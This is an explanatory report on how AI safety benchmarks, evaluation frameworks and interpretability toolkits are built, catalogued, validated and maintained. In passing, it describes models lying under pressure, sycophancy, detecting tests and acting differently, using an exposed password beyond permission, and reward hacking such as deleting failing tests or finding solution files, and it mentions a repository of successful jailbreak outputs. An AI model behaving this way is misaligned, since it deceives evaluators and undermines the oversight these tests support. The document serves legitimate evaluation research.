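# Benchmarks and evaluation tools for AI safety and interpretability, and how they are maintained

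## What these tools are and how they age

Researchers share benchmarks and evaluation tools for AI safety and use them to measure AI models. These include sets of test questions and tasks, software that gives the tasks to a model and scores the results, and code libraries for studying the computation inside a model. Most of these models are language models, which learn from very large amounts of text, respond to written instructions with more text, and can operate a computer if someone connects them to one. An *evaluation* is a procedure that gives a model tasks and scores what it does. A *benchmark* is an evaluation with a fixed set of items and a fixed scoring rule, so that people can compare models.

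*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports that several developers added safeguards to models they released in 2025 because pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, draft guidance published by the US standards agency NIST in January 2026, described consistent practices in the field as "only beginning to emerge".

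### From a safety question to a score

A safety team that wants to know whether a new model could break into computer systems needs tasks to test it on. Cybench, a cybersecurity benchmark, has forty, all from "capture the flag" competitions. In these competitions, human specialists look for a hidden string of characters, the flag, by breaking a cipher, attacking a deliberately weak program or searching through files. Each puzzle is an *item*, which includes a description, any files the solver needs, and the correct flag, known because the puzzle's maker hid it.

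Next the model needs instructions, called the *prompt*. In a typical prompt, from a small capture-the-flag evaluation in the UK AI Security Institute's *Tutorial*, the model reads that it is a capture-the-flag player, what format the flag has, and that it should explore the system with the tools available. Specifying the format matters because a model that finds the right string but submits only half of it fails the item, and a vague prompt makes that more likely.

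A language model only produces text, so to attack anything it needs a *scaffold*, the prompts, tools and control code that let it act as an agent. In the tutorial's scaffold, the model reasons about what to do, calls a tool, sees the result and repeats. It can run shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system) and Python code. It may submit an answer three times, and the run ends after thirty messages. The evaluator chooses these limits, and a model that would have found the flag on message 35 gets the same zero as one that was far from finding it. Abbas, Waggoner and Olive (2025), in *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository of AI Evaluations*, add that the best prompt and scaffold vary from model to model, so holding them constant doesn't guarantee a fair comparison.

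The model's commands run inside a *sandbox*, an isolated environment that keeps a model at work on an attack away from the evaluator's own machines. For Cybench, the maintainers of Inspect Evals, a public collection of ready-to-run evaluations, supply a Linux system full of security tools, on which the model can install whatever else it likes. According to Inspect Evals' *Cybench* page, one type of sandbox (Docker) leaves internet access unrestricted, and the evaluator must explicitly acknowledge the risk before using it. The other (Kubernetes) lets the evaluator limit which sites the model can reach. This is a security decision, but it also bears on the score, since a model with open internet access can go looking for somebody's published solution. (As it happens, one paragraph of that page has Kubernetes as the default and the next has Docker, so an evaluator would do well to check.)

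Then the *scorer* turns the model's submission into a mark. This is easy for a flag, because a few lines of code can search the answer for the correct string. Few safety questions have such clear answers. Another example in the tutorial is a question about how to store passwords securely, with the reference answer "strong hashing algorithms with salt like Argon2 or bcrypt". A good reply might share almost no words with that, so a model reads both and decides whether they match. The best automatic judges of whether two sentences mean the same thing are language models, which is a bit awkward when language models are also what is being tested. In the tutorial's example, the model being evaluated marks its own answers unless the evaluator names a different grader. Evaluators usually address this by checking the grader. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science,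 in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises them to compare a model's marks with human marks on a representative sample.

Finally, someone combines the marks into a *reported score*. In the Inspect Evals version of Cybench, this is the proportion of challenges solved, out of 39 because the maintainers dropped one over its software licence. But "the Cybench score" could also mean any of several columns on the original benchmark's leaderboard: the share of tasks a model solves without help, the share it solves when subtasks guide it through the intermediate steps, the share of subtasks it solves, or the hardest task it solved, measured by how long the first human team took.

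The same model can solve an item on one run and fail it on the next, so evaluators often run each item several times, and the score then depends on how they combine the runs. Suppose a model has a 30% chance of solving any given item on each independent try. Its expected score averaged over five tries is 30%, but if an item counts as solved when at least one of the five tries succeeds, the expected score is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. Both figures are legitimate. A safety team concerned about attackers who can keep retrying should care more about the second, while a company that wants reliable help with its own security should care more about the average.

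The number is still only a measure of how often one model, in one scaffold, found flags in 39 puzzles. Whether that is good evidence about real break-ins depends on *construct validity*, the extent to which a test measures what it is named after.

### Three kinds of safety test

The hacking example is a test of *capability*, meaning what a model can do. CeSIA, a French centre for AI safety, treats the distinction between capability and *propensity*, what a model tends to do, as the most fundamental one in the field. A third kind of test measures whether the *safeguards* a developer has added to a model prevent misuse.

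A capability test is meant to measure a model's best performance. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, places such tests before the developer adds safeguards in its *Preliminary Taxonomy of Pre-Deployment Frontier AI Safety Evaluations*. The taxonomy allows the evaluator to use every available means of improving the model's performance, including extra training, better prompts and better scaffolds. It also ties the test to a specific attacker, such as someone who has stolen the model but lacks the resources to train it much further. Refusals can hide what the model is capable of, because a model that declines to hack scores zero on the item whether or not it could have done it.

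Propensity tests need a different design, because coaxing the model would spoil them. The *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026) defines propensities as the behaviours a model may exhibit while completing tasks. Honesty is a common example. In the MASK benchmark, as *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) describes it, the evaluator starts with statements the model affirms when asked neutrally, then gives it instructions that press it to assert the opposite. The score is how often the model lies. Without the neutral question, the evaluator couldn't tell a lie from a mistake. *Strangers to Themselves* also tests sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) in a similar way. The model answers a multiple-choice question, the user insists on another option, and the evaluator counts how many initially correct answers the model abandons.

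A model may detect that it is being tested, which is a serious worry for tests meant to measure its ordinary behaviour. Its behaviour can change when the prompt contains signs of an evaluation that real users' prompts rarely contain. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science cautions that a model may have detected a test even if it never mentions being tested.

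Safeguard tests check a model after its developer has added protections. Some look for general weaknesses, such as a trick prompt that gets past every protection at once (a "jailbreak"). Others cover a single subject, such as whether the model still gives useful information about creating new pathogens. The Frontier Model Forum recommends repeating these tests whenever the developer changes the training data or the protections, trains the model further, gives it a new tool or builds it into a larger system. A result therefore goes out of date quickly, even if the test itself is sound.

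One hacking puzzle could serve all three purposes. To measure capability, the evaluator turns the safeguards off and helps the model as much as possible. To test the safeguards, the evaluator leaves them on and acts as a malicious user. To test whether the model oversteps its permissions, the evaluator gives it a routine administrative task on a machine where someone has left a password exposed, and watches whether it uses the password. Suppose the model attacks successfully in 5% of cases. In the capability test, this means the model is a weak hacker, but in the safeguard test it might be a very strong hacker whose safeguards block most attacks. Whether those safeguards are good enough depends on how much damage one successful attack does. A 5% score on hacking tasks is therefore nearly useless unless it is reported with the test conditions.

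### The benchmark and the software that runs it

Cybench is a benchmark, whereas Inspect, which the UK AI Security Institute created, is an *evaluation framework*, meaning software that runs many evaluations on many models in one format. Inspect handles tasks common to all evaluations, such as sending prompts to a model, recovering from errors and keeping logs. Before such shared software, organisations wrote their own versions of the same benchmarks. Allaire writes in *Announcing Inspect Evals* that this led to duplicated work and a lack of peer review.

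A benchmark is separate from the framework that runs it, though people do confuse the two. As the UK AI Security Institute's *Tasks* page explains, an evaluator who starts a run can use settings to change the scaffold, the sandbox and the limits on time or messages, while the items and the scorer stay as the benchmark's author wrote them. Where a model does the marking, the evaluator can often change that model too. So two teams can both truthfully report that they ran Cybench in Inspect even though they gave their models rather different tests. A fault in the framework may affect every benchmark that runs on it, whereas a wrong answer key affects only one.

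### Looking inside a model

Everything so far concerns behaviour. *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* (2026) points out that behavioural benchmarks show what models do, "but not how or why". Researchers in mechanistic interpretability try to fill that gap by studying a model's internal computation.

A language model computes many intermediate numbers, called *activations*, layer by layer before it produces the next word. An interpretability toolkit is a code library that lets researchers read or change these activations at points in the model's code called *hooks*. Ordinary machine-learning software mostly doesn't need this access, because it is optimised for training models rather than examining trained ones. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) describes one of the best-known toolkits, TransformerLens, which Neel Nanda originally developed. It lets researchers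 store, modify, remove or replace activations while the model is running.

One simple experiment requires both reading and changing a model's activations. The researcher gives the model the words "The capital of France is" and saves the activations at a certain layer. Then the researcher gives it "The capital of Italy is", replaces the activations at that layer with the saved ones, and lets the rest of the computation run normally. If the model now answers "Paris" instead of "Rome", the replaced activations carried information that determined the answer. This is *activation patching*, which *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) defines as measuring how the output would have changed if one component's output came from a different input. If the model still answers "Rome", the result is less conclusive, because the model may hold the same information in several places.

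Experiments like this produce explanations, such as "this part of the model looks up the country", which somebody then has to check. A capture-the-flag puzzle has a known flag to check against, but nobody has an answer key for the inside of a real model. Developers design the procedure by which a model learns, but they don't specify what it learns and can't look it up afterwards. This makes it hard to tell whether an explanation reflects the model's actual computation or is a story that humans have imposed on it, a danger that *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) describes.

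Interpretability methods are hard to compare because researchers judge them by different measures. According to Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, researchers judge sparse autoencoders (small networks that break activations down into hopefully meaningful parts) by how accurately they reconstruct the activations. They judge other methods by how much of a behaviour they recover or change, although people use all of these methods to steer what a model says. The survey also criticises the habit of showcasing the best examples. These practices leave newcomers with no way of knowing which method to trust, so the field needs benchmarks that test the methods rather than the models.

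Such benchmarks need a way around the missing answer key. One way is to build a known answer into the model. *Pando* (2026) trained models to follow a known decision tree, a fixed sequence of yes-or-no rules, and scored interpretability methods by how much they improved predictions of the model's behaviour on new cases. This key is exact, but a model built to contain a simple rule may be easier to interpret than one that learned its behaviour from internet text, or just different from it. Another way is to check whether a new method reaches the same explanations that earlier researchers published. This uses real models, but the key is only as accurate as the earlier research.

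A third way is to test an explanation by intervention. If a researcher thinks that certain components produce a behaviour, disabling them should damage it. Barez and colleagues define the *necessity* of a set of components as

necessity = 1 − (performance with the components disabled ÷ normal performance).

*Necessity* is the share of normal performance lost when a researcher disables a component. If disabling it lowers a model's performance at naming capitals from 0.9 to 0.3, its necessity is 1 − 0.3/0.9, or about 0.67. *Sufficiency* is the share of normal performance that remains when the researcher disables everything else. Neither measure requires an answer key showing which components matter. But if two components do the same job, disabling one may not reduce performance, and its necessity score would then be zero even though it was working.

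### How the tools age

All of these instruments depend on things that keep changing after release. The main ways in which they age are these:

- Models outgrow the test. Once the leading models all find nearly every flag, their scores no longer separate them, a state that evaluators call saturation.
- Items leak. Puzzles and solutions end up on the web and then in the text from which the next model learns, and its score partly reflects memory.
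- Items turn out to be wrong, because the key has an error or a puzzle lacks a file that the solver needs. The fault is there from the first day but matters most once models get good: with 39 challenges, a single impossible one caps the score at 97%.
- The tested concept changes. What counts as hate speech shifts as words take on new meanings, and even the reference answer about password storage records what specialists recommended at one particular time.
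- The code stops running. Cybench, for example, downloads parts of its challenges from a public registry, and like any software it relies on packages that other people can alter or withdraw.
- New model designs break the interpretability libraries, since a hook attaches to a particular place in a model's code and the new design may not have that place. TransformerLens needs a manual adaptation for each new architecture, as Dumas explains in *nnterp* (2025).

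Some of these problems are easy to notice, such as a failed download, which usually produces an error message. Others are harder to spot. A leaked item raises the score and a wrong answer key slightly lowers it, but neither change looks unusual in a table of results. Repairs can also make scores harder to compare. The Inspect Evals maintainers removed the Cybench challenge with the licensing problem in March 2026, so scores from that February and that April are based on slightly different sets of challenges.

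## Finding an evaluation and judging what it measures

Researchers have published hundreds of safety benchmarks, so a team that wants to test a model for sycophancy or hacking skill rarely has to write the test from scratch. Several public catalogues list these benchmarks, and an entry may be working code, a table of scores, or little more than a description and a link. Catalogues also go out of date. Stanford's HELM stopped adding results in June 2026, and the widely used Papers with Code disappeared in 2025. Judging what a test measures is harder than finding one, because a benchmark with "safety" in its title may mostly measure how capable a model is, or how often it refuses.

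### Inspect Evals and its register

For anyone who wants something to run, Inspect Evals is probably the best place to start. It began in May 2024 as a set of examples for the Inspect framework. Contributors sent in code, which went into one shared package, and by 2026 the package held over 120 evaluations with over 200 tasks between them, according to Inspect Evals' *About the Register*. (A task is the unit that Inspect runs, and one evaluation can have several. In February 2026 UK AISI, the institute behind Inspect, credited the same collection with "over 1000" evaluations, presumably counting in some other unit, so it isn't worth choosing a catalogue by its total.)

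On 8 May 2026 the maintainers of Inspect Evals stopped accepting code for new evaluations. Contributors now keep the code in their own repositories (online folders that store code with its full history) and send Inspect Evals a short text file pointing to it. These files make up the Inspect Evals Register. The maintainers made the change because of two conflicts between things users want.

One conflict is between stability and ease of use. People want an evaluation to give the same result next year, which in practice means fixing the exact version of every software package it relies on. They also want to install the whole collection with one command, but a single installation can't work if two evaluations need different versions of the same package. Giving each evaluation an isolated environment would solve this, but the maintainers found that it made the collection harder to use and develop.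 Package restrictions still affect the current release, Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), which warns that SciKnowEval doesn't run on Python 3.13 or later because one of its packages installs only on older versions.

The other conflict is between quality and openness to contributions. Users want evaluations that someone has checked, but thorough checking takes a lot of work (the next section describes how Inspect Evals does it). When every submission had to pass a full review, contributing became slow and the reviewing didn't scale. The maintainers cite Helm charts, a collection of installation recipes for server software (unrelated to Stanford's HELM), which also outgrew a single repository. Its maintainers moved to a central index that points to code elsewhere.

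An outside repository has to meet four requirements. It must:

- list Inspect among the packages it depends on;
- mark each task with Inspect's `@task` label, so that the framework can find it;
- include a standard Python project file, so that other people can install it;
- pin its external assets, meaning that it fixes the exact version of any data it downloads.

None of these concerns what the evaluation measures. The fourth, pinning assets, matters most for getting the same result twice, but it seems to be the least enforced. As of June 2026, the Register's user guide lists only the first three, and none of the checks that Inspect Evals describes there tests whether assets are pinned. A listing can therefore point to an exact version of the code even though the dataset that code downloads has since changed.

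Five automatic checks run on every submission, and nobody can waive them. The text file must have the right format, the repository must be public on GitHub, and the entry must identify a specific commit (a saved state of the code). The names can't clash with those of existing evaluations, and a submission can add at most ten entries. If the entry is new, or changes what it points to, the language model Claude then reads the code. It checks that the declared tasks exist, that each has a dataset and a scorer, and that the description matches the code. It also looks for security problems, such as stealing passwords or running a model's commands outside a sandbox. Failing this review also blocks the listing, though a maintainer can override it.

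Inspect Evals can list an evaluation that resembles an existing one; the resemblance only produces a warning. More importantly, it can also list an evaluation that falls short of its own guidelines on validity, scoring and versioning. Contributors once had to follow these guidelines to be listed. Now Inspect Evals asks contributors to read them, and plans to show users how well each entry follows them.

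So a listing is decent evidence that the code exists, does roughly what its description says and won't harm the user's computer, but it is little evidence that the test is good. Even the "runnability" check involves only reading the code, which is weaker evidence that it works than a successful run.

Installing one external evaluation can't break another, new ones should appear sooner, and each entry points to a version that a named person has vouched for. But users have to copy, install and run each external evaluation separately, and judge its quality themselves. They also depend on its author to keep the repository online, since a pinned commit doesn't help if the owner deletes the repository. The older evaluations remain in the shared package and work as before, so it helps to check first which kind of entry one has found.

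Generality Labs, a London nonprofit, now maintains the package and published version 0.30.0 on 23 November 2026. It accepts code changes only from contributors it has approved in advance, but anyone can report a fault and upload the logs that show it.

### Four other catalogues

SafetyPrompts.com lists datasets but doesn't provide software to run them. Röttger, Pernisi and colleagues (2025) reviewed 144 of these datasets in *SafetyPrompts* and found that few are in languages other than English and few resemble what real users type. They also found that developers and popular benchmarks use only a small fraction of the available datasets, and that the selection is idiosyncratic. By 4 April 2025 the site listed 149 datasets: 55 on safety in general, 35 on bias, 26 on one narrow aspect of safety, 23 on values and 10 others.

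The entries record details that are tedious to find in papers, such as who or what wrote the prompts and which licence applies. They also show where datasets overlap. According to Paul Röttger's *A Living Catalogue of Open Datasets for LLM Safety*, JBBBehaviours (100 unsafe requests) and SGBench (1,442 malicious ones) both include prompts from an older dataset, AdvBench, so a model that does well on both has partly passed the same test twice. Röttger maintains the site himself. He originally planned continuous updates, but a copy from November 2025 still carried the April date. The site is a good guide to datasets from before 2025 but covers later ones poorly.

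HELM (Holistic Evaluation of Language Models) is an evaluation framework and a set of leaderboards, including Stanford CRFM's HELM Safety. Under Stanford CRFM's *Maintenance Mode Policy*, volunteers have maintained HELM since 1 June 2026, as their time allows. They still welcome well-known new tests and models into the code but no longer add evaluations to the leaderboards, which are now a historical record. The core software will probably keep working for a long time, but individual tests may stop working because many call outside services that change, and model providers withdraw old models.

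The *AI Benchmarking Hub* (2024) from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, collects benchmark results and is free to download and reuse with credit. According to Epoch's *Included benchmarks*, 59 of the hub's benchmarks feed an index of general capability that covers 264 models. Epoch runs 13 of these itself, takes results for 32 from other groups' leaderboards and relies on developers' own reports for the remaining 14. Cybench is among those 14, so its scores there come from whatever scaffolds the developers used. The index also uses each model's highest score across settings such as thinking effort, which suits a capability test but would be wrong for a propensity test.

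The Interp Explorer, on the platform Neuronpedia, lists interpretability tools, papers and replications by topic. Lin, Chanin and Hanna (2026) launched it as a public beta on 21 April, in *Interp Explorer, Circuit Tracing w/ Attention, and Weight-Sparse Transformers*. They reasoned that AI had made new interpretability tools cheap to build, often with just a few dollars and a good prompt, and that nobody could keep track of the results. Anyone can add entries, including YouTube videos, and there is little quality control. Neuronpedia published five more posts on its blog, *The Residual Stream*, between May and mid-October 2026, and none has the Explorer in its title. That is only weak evidence about whether people still add entries, so a user should check the dates of entries before assuming that a topic is complete.

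### What happened to Papers with Code

Papers with Code started in 2018 as a community site that linked machine-learning papers to code and to tables of results. Anyone could add a result, including people unconnected to the original paper. In 2019 it joined Facebook AI, with assurances that it would stay a "neutral, open and free resource". It disappeared in mid-2025.

Accounts differ on how much was lost with it. Coursera says it held over 18,000 papers and 1,500 leaderboards, and that the data is still public. López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca (2026), in *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible*, think the loss can't be fully recovered. They say the losses include historical result tables, leaderboards and, above all, links to independent implementations, which weren't in the papers because outsiders had added them. Both accounts may be partly right, since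 a bulk copy of the data can survive even if the live site and the people who corrected it are gone.

Hugging Face, a company that hosts models and datasets, offered a successor on its own platform, but this successor accepted only results for models published there. A fuller revival came in May 2026, when a Hugging Face engineer relaunched the site. *Relaunching PapersWithCode with new features* (Niels, 2026) reported about 3,000 evaluation results after the first week. The site again depends on one company's staff.

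Many researchers used Perspective, a Google service that scored text for toxicity, as their standard measure. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau et al., 2026) surveyed 241 papers that used or studied Perspective and found, among other problems, that results shifted when Google retrained the underlying model without telling anyone. The paper concludes that a research field should own its measuring infrastructure. That would be hard for a single safety team, but a team can at least save its own copy of the code, items and published results it relies on.

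### What safety benchmarks leave out

Once a team has found a candidate evaluation, it has to decide whether the score measures what the title claims. Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026), in *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, give the broadest picture of what to expect. They searched the main machine-learning, language and AI ethics conferences, along with preprints, for papers that introduced a safety benchmark, and then classified the benchmarks in batches. New patterns stopped appearing after 160 benchmarks, and they continued to 210 to make sure. A second author checked each classification. The authors treat their exact counts as indicative, which seems right because many of the categories require judgement.

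They first sorted the 210 benchmarks by what people already knew about the risk. Of these, 170 test for well-documented problems, for instance with a fixed list of known jailbreaks. Another 33 search for new forms of expected problems, for instance by generating new jailbreaks automatically. Only 5 cover problems that researchers had studied in other fields but safety testers had overlooked, and 2 can reveal problems nobody had anticipated.

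This imbalance is less serious than it looks, because a benchmark more or less by definition has fixed items, and nobody can write an item about a problem that no one has thought of. But the figures do show that a team can't rely on benchmarks alone to discover new dangers and needs open-ended testing as well. It would help if benchmark developers stated which risks they leave out, but they do so for only 72 of the 210 benchmarks.

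The scores tend to be crude. In 166 of the benchmarks, the main or only measure is a pass-or-fail rate. Only 36 distinguish more serious harms from less serious ones, and just 14 of those support the distinction with earlier research, an industry standard or a usage policy. Nearly all (198) mention some uncertainty, though usually in a disclaimer.

Construct validity is the hardest thing to judge from a catalogue entry, because a safety score measures the original concern only through a series of substitutes. Suppose the concern is that a chatbot will help people commit crimes. The benchmark represents those crimes with a list of scenarios, and each scenario with a prompt. A grader then labels each reply "refused" or "complied", and the score is the percentage refused. Each of these substitutes can fail separately. A model that refuses everything gets a perfect score, which is why JBBBehaviours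 includes 100 harmless requests as a control. A model that complies may still give a useless answer. And 143 of the 210 benchmarks use only isolated exchanges of one prompt and one reply, whereas a real user who gets a refusal can rephrase the request or spread it over a long conversation.

Even a sound refusal rate doesn't tell how often harmful replies will reach users. Yu and colleagues propose a simple correction:

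calibrated frequency = (1 − refusal rate) × share of real queries in that category

They apply it to Claude 3 Haiku, a model from 2024, using a collection of about a million real chatbot queries. The model refused 80.6% of a benchmark's requests for sexual content and 84.8% of those about violence and extremism, which looks like much the same performance. But sexual content made up 5.93% of real queries, and violence and extremism 0.79%. The calibrated frequencies are 0.194 × 0.0593, or about 1 query in 87, and 0.152 × 0.0079, or about 1 in 830. (The table in the paper's main text swaps some of these figures between the two categories. Its appendix has them right.)

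I'd be careful with such numbers.

The multiplication assumes that real requests in a category resemble the benchmark's, but much of the sexual content users request may be fiction that a model could reasonably write. It also leaves out severity, and one useful answer to a would-be attacker could do more harm than many embarrassing stories.

A second example from the same paper, a small benchmark of American teenagers' mental-health conversations, shows how much exposure can affect the result. In scenarios about suicide attempts, gpt-5.6-sol and claude-sonnet-5 each fell short of a "good" response in 12.5% of cases. Yet the estimated burden of potential harm was about 14 times as high for the OpenAI model, because far more teenagers use ChatGPT. A public-health agency might want that figure, but it would mislead someone trying to choose the safer model. The grading was also fairly rough.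 A language model graded the replies, and its grades exactly matched an expert's on 77% of a sample of only 30.

Some safety researchers object to this style of calculation. Yu and colleagues cite Dobbe, who argues that AI failures come from complicated interactions between people, institutions and software, so multiplying probabilities can give false reassurance. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear and aviation engineers face the same difficulty, and use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude while adding safety margins and other kinds of analysis. That is a fair defence of using rough estimates as one input, but not of presenting a single number as the risk.

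Their ten recommendations follow from these gaps. On coverage, benchmark developers should state what they leave out, keep looking for new failures, and treat known machine-learning problems, such as poor performance on unfamiliar data, as safety problems. On risk, they should describe a result as an observed rate instead of a probability and relate it to real use, justify any severity scale, and report uncertainty. On validity, they should define the harm and say whose judgement defines it, record the versions of everything involved, draw scenarios from real use, and revise the benchmark with the people it concerns. An accompanying checklist marks each item by the effort it requires, which is low for stating exclusions and among the highest for involving affected communities.

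### Safety or general capability?

A safety score can also rise just because models become more capable overall. *Safetywashing* (Ren, Basart and colleagues, 2024) takes its title from the practice of misrepresenting such gains as progress in safety, and introduces a test to identify benchmarks that make this easy.

The test starts with a table *B* that has a row for each model and a column for each of 12 ordinary capability benchmarks, covering things like mathematics, medicine and common sense. Ren and colleagues rescale every column to the same mean and spread. They then use principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of columns along which the models differ most, written PC₁. For the 26 chat models in the study, this one combination captured 70.8% of all the variation in the table, so it is a reasonable stand-in for general capability. The score of model *i* is

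capabilities scoreᵢ = (*B* · PC₁)ᵢ

On this scale, Llama-3 70B Instruct scored 4.58 and Qwen-1.5 0.5B-Chat scored −7.56. Finally, they take a safety benchmark, adjust its scores if necessary so that higher means safer, and compute Spearman's correlation, which compares only rankings, between those scores and the capabilities scores. The correlation is 100% if the more capable of any two models is always the safer one, around zero if the rankings are unrelated, and negative if more capable models tend to be less safe.

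The authors judged what counts as high by using the average correlation between capability benchmarks, 67.5%, as a reference. They call anything below 40% low. Two popular measures of how well a model satisfies human preferences, which developers often describe as alignment, had high correlations of 78.7% for MT-Bench and 62.1% for Chatbot Arena. Each measure's correlation with training compute was almost identical to its first figure, at 79.8% for MT-Bench and 61.5% for Chatbot Arena.

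*The Bitter Lesson for AI Safety Research*, a companion post to the study, reports that around half of the safety benchmarks tested correlated highly with capability, including TruthfulQA, a test of truthfulness. Tests of bias had relatively low correlations. Adversarial robustness, meaning resistance to inputs designed to make a model fail, had a high correlation for fixed attacks and a relatively low one for attacks adapted to the model. The post lists jailbreak resistance among the properties that aren't strongly correlated with capability. The correlation was negative for sycophancy and for WMDP, a test of knowledge useful for building weapons. A negative correlation is close to inevitable for WMDP, since a model with more general knowledge also has more knowledge of weapons.

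A benchmark may correlate highly with capability because the companies that spend most on training also spend most on making their models safe. The safety and capability scores would then rise together even if the benchmark measured safety perfectly. Ren and colleagues partly address this by repeating the analysis on base models, which have not yet had the training that turns them into chat assistants. MT-Bench still correlated with capability at 64.2%, which makes the spending explanation less plausible for MT-Bench but doesn't settle the matter for other benchmarks.

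The sample is also small. If all 26 chat models had a Chatbot Arena score, the usual approximation would give the 62.1% a 95% interval of roughly 30% to 80%, which includes values the authors would call low. Several of the models belong to the same families, so the true uncertainty is probably larger.

A commenter on the companion post raised a different problem. One of the paper's diagrams describes a benchmark as open to safetywashing if it has a high correlation and a high "slope", but the methods section never defines slope. The commenter pointed out that if slope means the slope of a fitted line, then all it adds to the correlation is how widely the safety scores vary. Reporting that spread directly would be clearer. The spread matters because a company can claim little safety progress from a score that rises reliably with capability but only from 91% to 92%.

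The authors limit their analysis to benchmarks that researchers try to improve their scores on. They exclude those that check whether a model has reached some dangerous level of ability, such as Cybench, which ought to correlate with general capability. They also caution that the correlations can change as models improve. TruthfulQA correlated less with capability among weaker models, and the authors expected the same pattern for sycophancy. Their figures come from models from 2024 or earlier, so they are a reason to repeat the test on current models but not much of a guide to what it would find.

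Repeating the safetywashing analysis is easier now, because Epoch AI's index supplies ready-made capability scores. An evaluator would run the safety benchmark on a few dozen of the models in the index and correlate the two rankings. A high correlation would mean that a better safety score is weak evidence of any specific safety work. A low correlation would not by itself show that the benchmark measures safety, since a benchmark that produced random numbers would also have a correlation near zero. Yu and colleagues treat the safetywashing finding as one more way in which a benchmark's score can fail to measure what the benchmark is named for.

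### A selection checklist

- Write down in one sentence what the score is supposed to support, and whether that is a claim about capability, propensity or safeguards.
- Read some items and the scoring rule. Work out how a model could score well without being safer, for example by refusing everything, and look for control items that would catch it.
- Find the list of what the benchmark leaves out. If there isn't one, check at least the languages, the length of the conversations and whether the model has tools.
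- See whether the authors report uncertainty, and whether a trivial failure counts as much as a grave one.
- For a propensity or safeguard test, look for its correlation with general capability, or compute it on current models.
- If a second benchmark is meant to confirm the first, check that they don't share prompts.
- Find out when someone last updated the entry, and whether the catalogue's maintainers reviewed the evaluation or only listed it.
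- Save the code, the items and the licence, along with the exact commit, before building anything on them.

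## Getting a published benchmark to run and checking its score

Published benchmark code often fails on somebody else's computer. In *Benchmark of Benchmarks*, Chu, Shen and colleagues (2026) tested the code of 31 safety benchmarks, all they could find from 30 November 2022, the day ChatGPT launched, to 1 November 2024 on three topics: jailbreaks, hallucination (false statements that sound right) and prompt injection (text that an attacker adds to mislead a model). Two doctoral researchers separately followed the instructions in each repository, and gave up if the example scripts still didn't run after four hours. The testing took over 220 person-hours. When the two researchers got different results, the study counted the better one, so its success rates are, if anything, too high.

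Of the 31 papers, 12 (39%) had code that ran without changes. Another 9 had code that ran after the testers repaired it, 3 had code that never ran, and 7 had no code to try. (The paper later says 61% of repositories need modifications, but that figure wrongly includes the 7 papers without code.) The most common faults were mismatched package versions and file paths that didn't exist on the tester's machine. Even the working code took about two hours on average to debug and run. Only 5 papers (16%) came with a flawless installation guide.

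Only 2 repositories (6% of the papers) included ethical notes. The repository for JailbreakBench's results contains 940 answers from successful jailbreaks, including phishing instructions, in plain text and without a warning. A warning would hardly deter anyone who wants such material, so the poor installation guides probably matter more for most users.

For comparison, Chu and colleagues collected 382 papers that covered the same topics but didn't introduce a benchmark. Only 44% of these had public code, compared with 87% of the benchmark papers.

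Researchers seem to care whether the code works but not how well it is written. Papers with runnable code collected citations significantly faster than papers with no accessible code. Citations also rose with the prominence of a paper's best-known author, but they had no significant correlation with measures of coding standards, such as the score from Pylint, a program that checks Python code for errors and poor style. The lack of correlation with coding standards is weak evidence, because with 27 repositories a correlation has to reach nearly 0.4 to count as significant, even before correcting for the number of comparisons. A moderate preference for well-written code could easily have gone unnoticed. Citations are also only a rough measure of use, since people cite many benchmarks they never run.

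The study found no clear improvement in code quality over the two years it covered, but it included only two benchmarks from the first six months and three from the last six. It provides little evidence about benchmarks published since, or about agent evaluations like Cybench, which have more parts that can break.

### How one missing version number can affect results

The fault most likely to affect scores is an unpinned dependency. A *dependency* is a package that the code relies on, and if the author doesn't pin its version, the installer usually fetches the newest one. Of the 27 repositories, 21 use OpenAI's Python library, which replaced its old commands in version 1.0. Four of these used the old commands without pinning the library's version, so they stopped working once version 1.0 came out. Two more mixed old and new commands, so no single version of the library could run them.

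The two testers repaired these faults differently. One rewrote the commands using OpenAI's migration guide. The other added code that translated the old commands, or altered the library itself. Both repairs worked, but they produced two different versions of the benchmark. Two research groups in this position could both report results under the benchmark's name without mentioning that they had changed it.

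Chu and colleagues cite a user's report that two versions of the library gave significantly different responses to the same prompt, which suggests that the two repairs could lead to different scores. They didn't measure whether the scores differed, so their study doesn't show how often scores would differ or by how much. Many people would now give such a repair to a coding agent, which saves time but may well produce another undocumented version.

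Benchmark authors can prevent most of this by pinning the version of every important package and including a small example that users can run to check their setup. A *container*, which packages the code with its whole software environment, is safer still, but only one of the repositories offered one.

### Porting a benchmark

Many teams avoid the original code by using a *port*, a version that somebody has rewritten for a framework such as Inspect. They then depend on whoever wrote the port to have checked that it measures the same thing. Abbas and colleagues describe how the Inspect Evals maintainers did this in July 2025, when volunteers wrote ports in five-week cohorts of five to ten engineers under one project manager. (New evaluations now go through the register, which has lighter checks, but the procedure is still a good model for anyone porting a benchmark.)

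1. The contributor writes a plan that covers the scope of the evaluation, its method, its scoring and how to verify the port. The project manager and another volunteer review the plan before any coding starts.
2. The contributor writes the code, and the same kind of review follows.
3. Unit tests check individual parts of the code. Every custom tool and scorer needs one. For a capture-the-flag scorer, a test might submit the right flag, a wrong flag and half a flag. Other tests check that the code can still reach outside resources, such as a dataset on Hugging Face.
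4. Another person runs the evaluation end to end, from loading the items to the final score.
5. Someone reads the logs to verify that a leading model or a human could actually complete the items.
6. The contributor runs a leading model and compares its score with the one from the reference implementation. The two should match within 5%.

Reading the logs can show whether a score is too low because a tool broke or too high because of *reward hacking*, where a model exploits a loophole instead of doing the task. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science gives examples such as looking up the answers online, removing a test that the model's code fails, or finding a solution file left in the sandbox. It suggests using language models to scan large numbers of logs for cheating, after checking the scanner against human labels.

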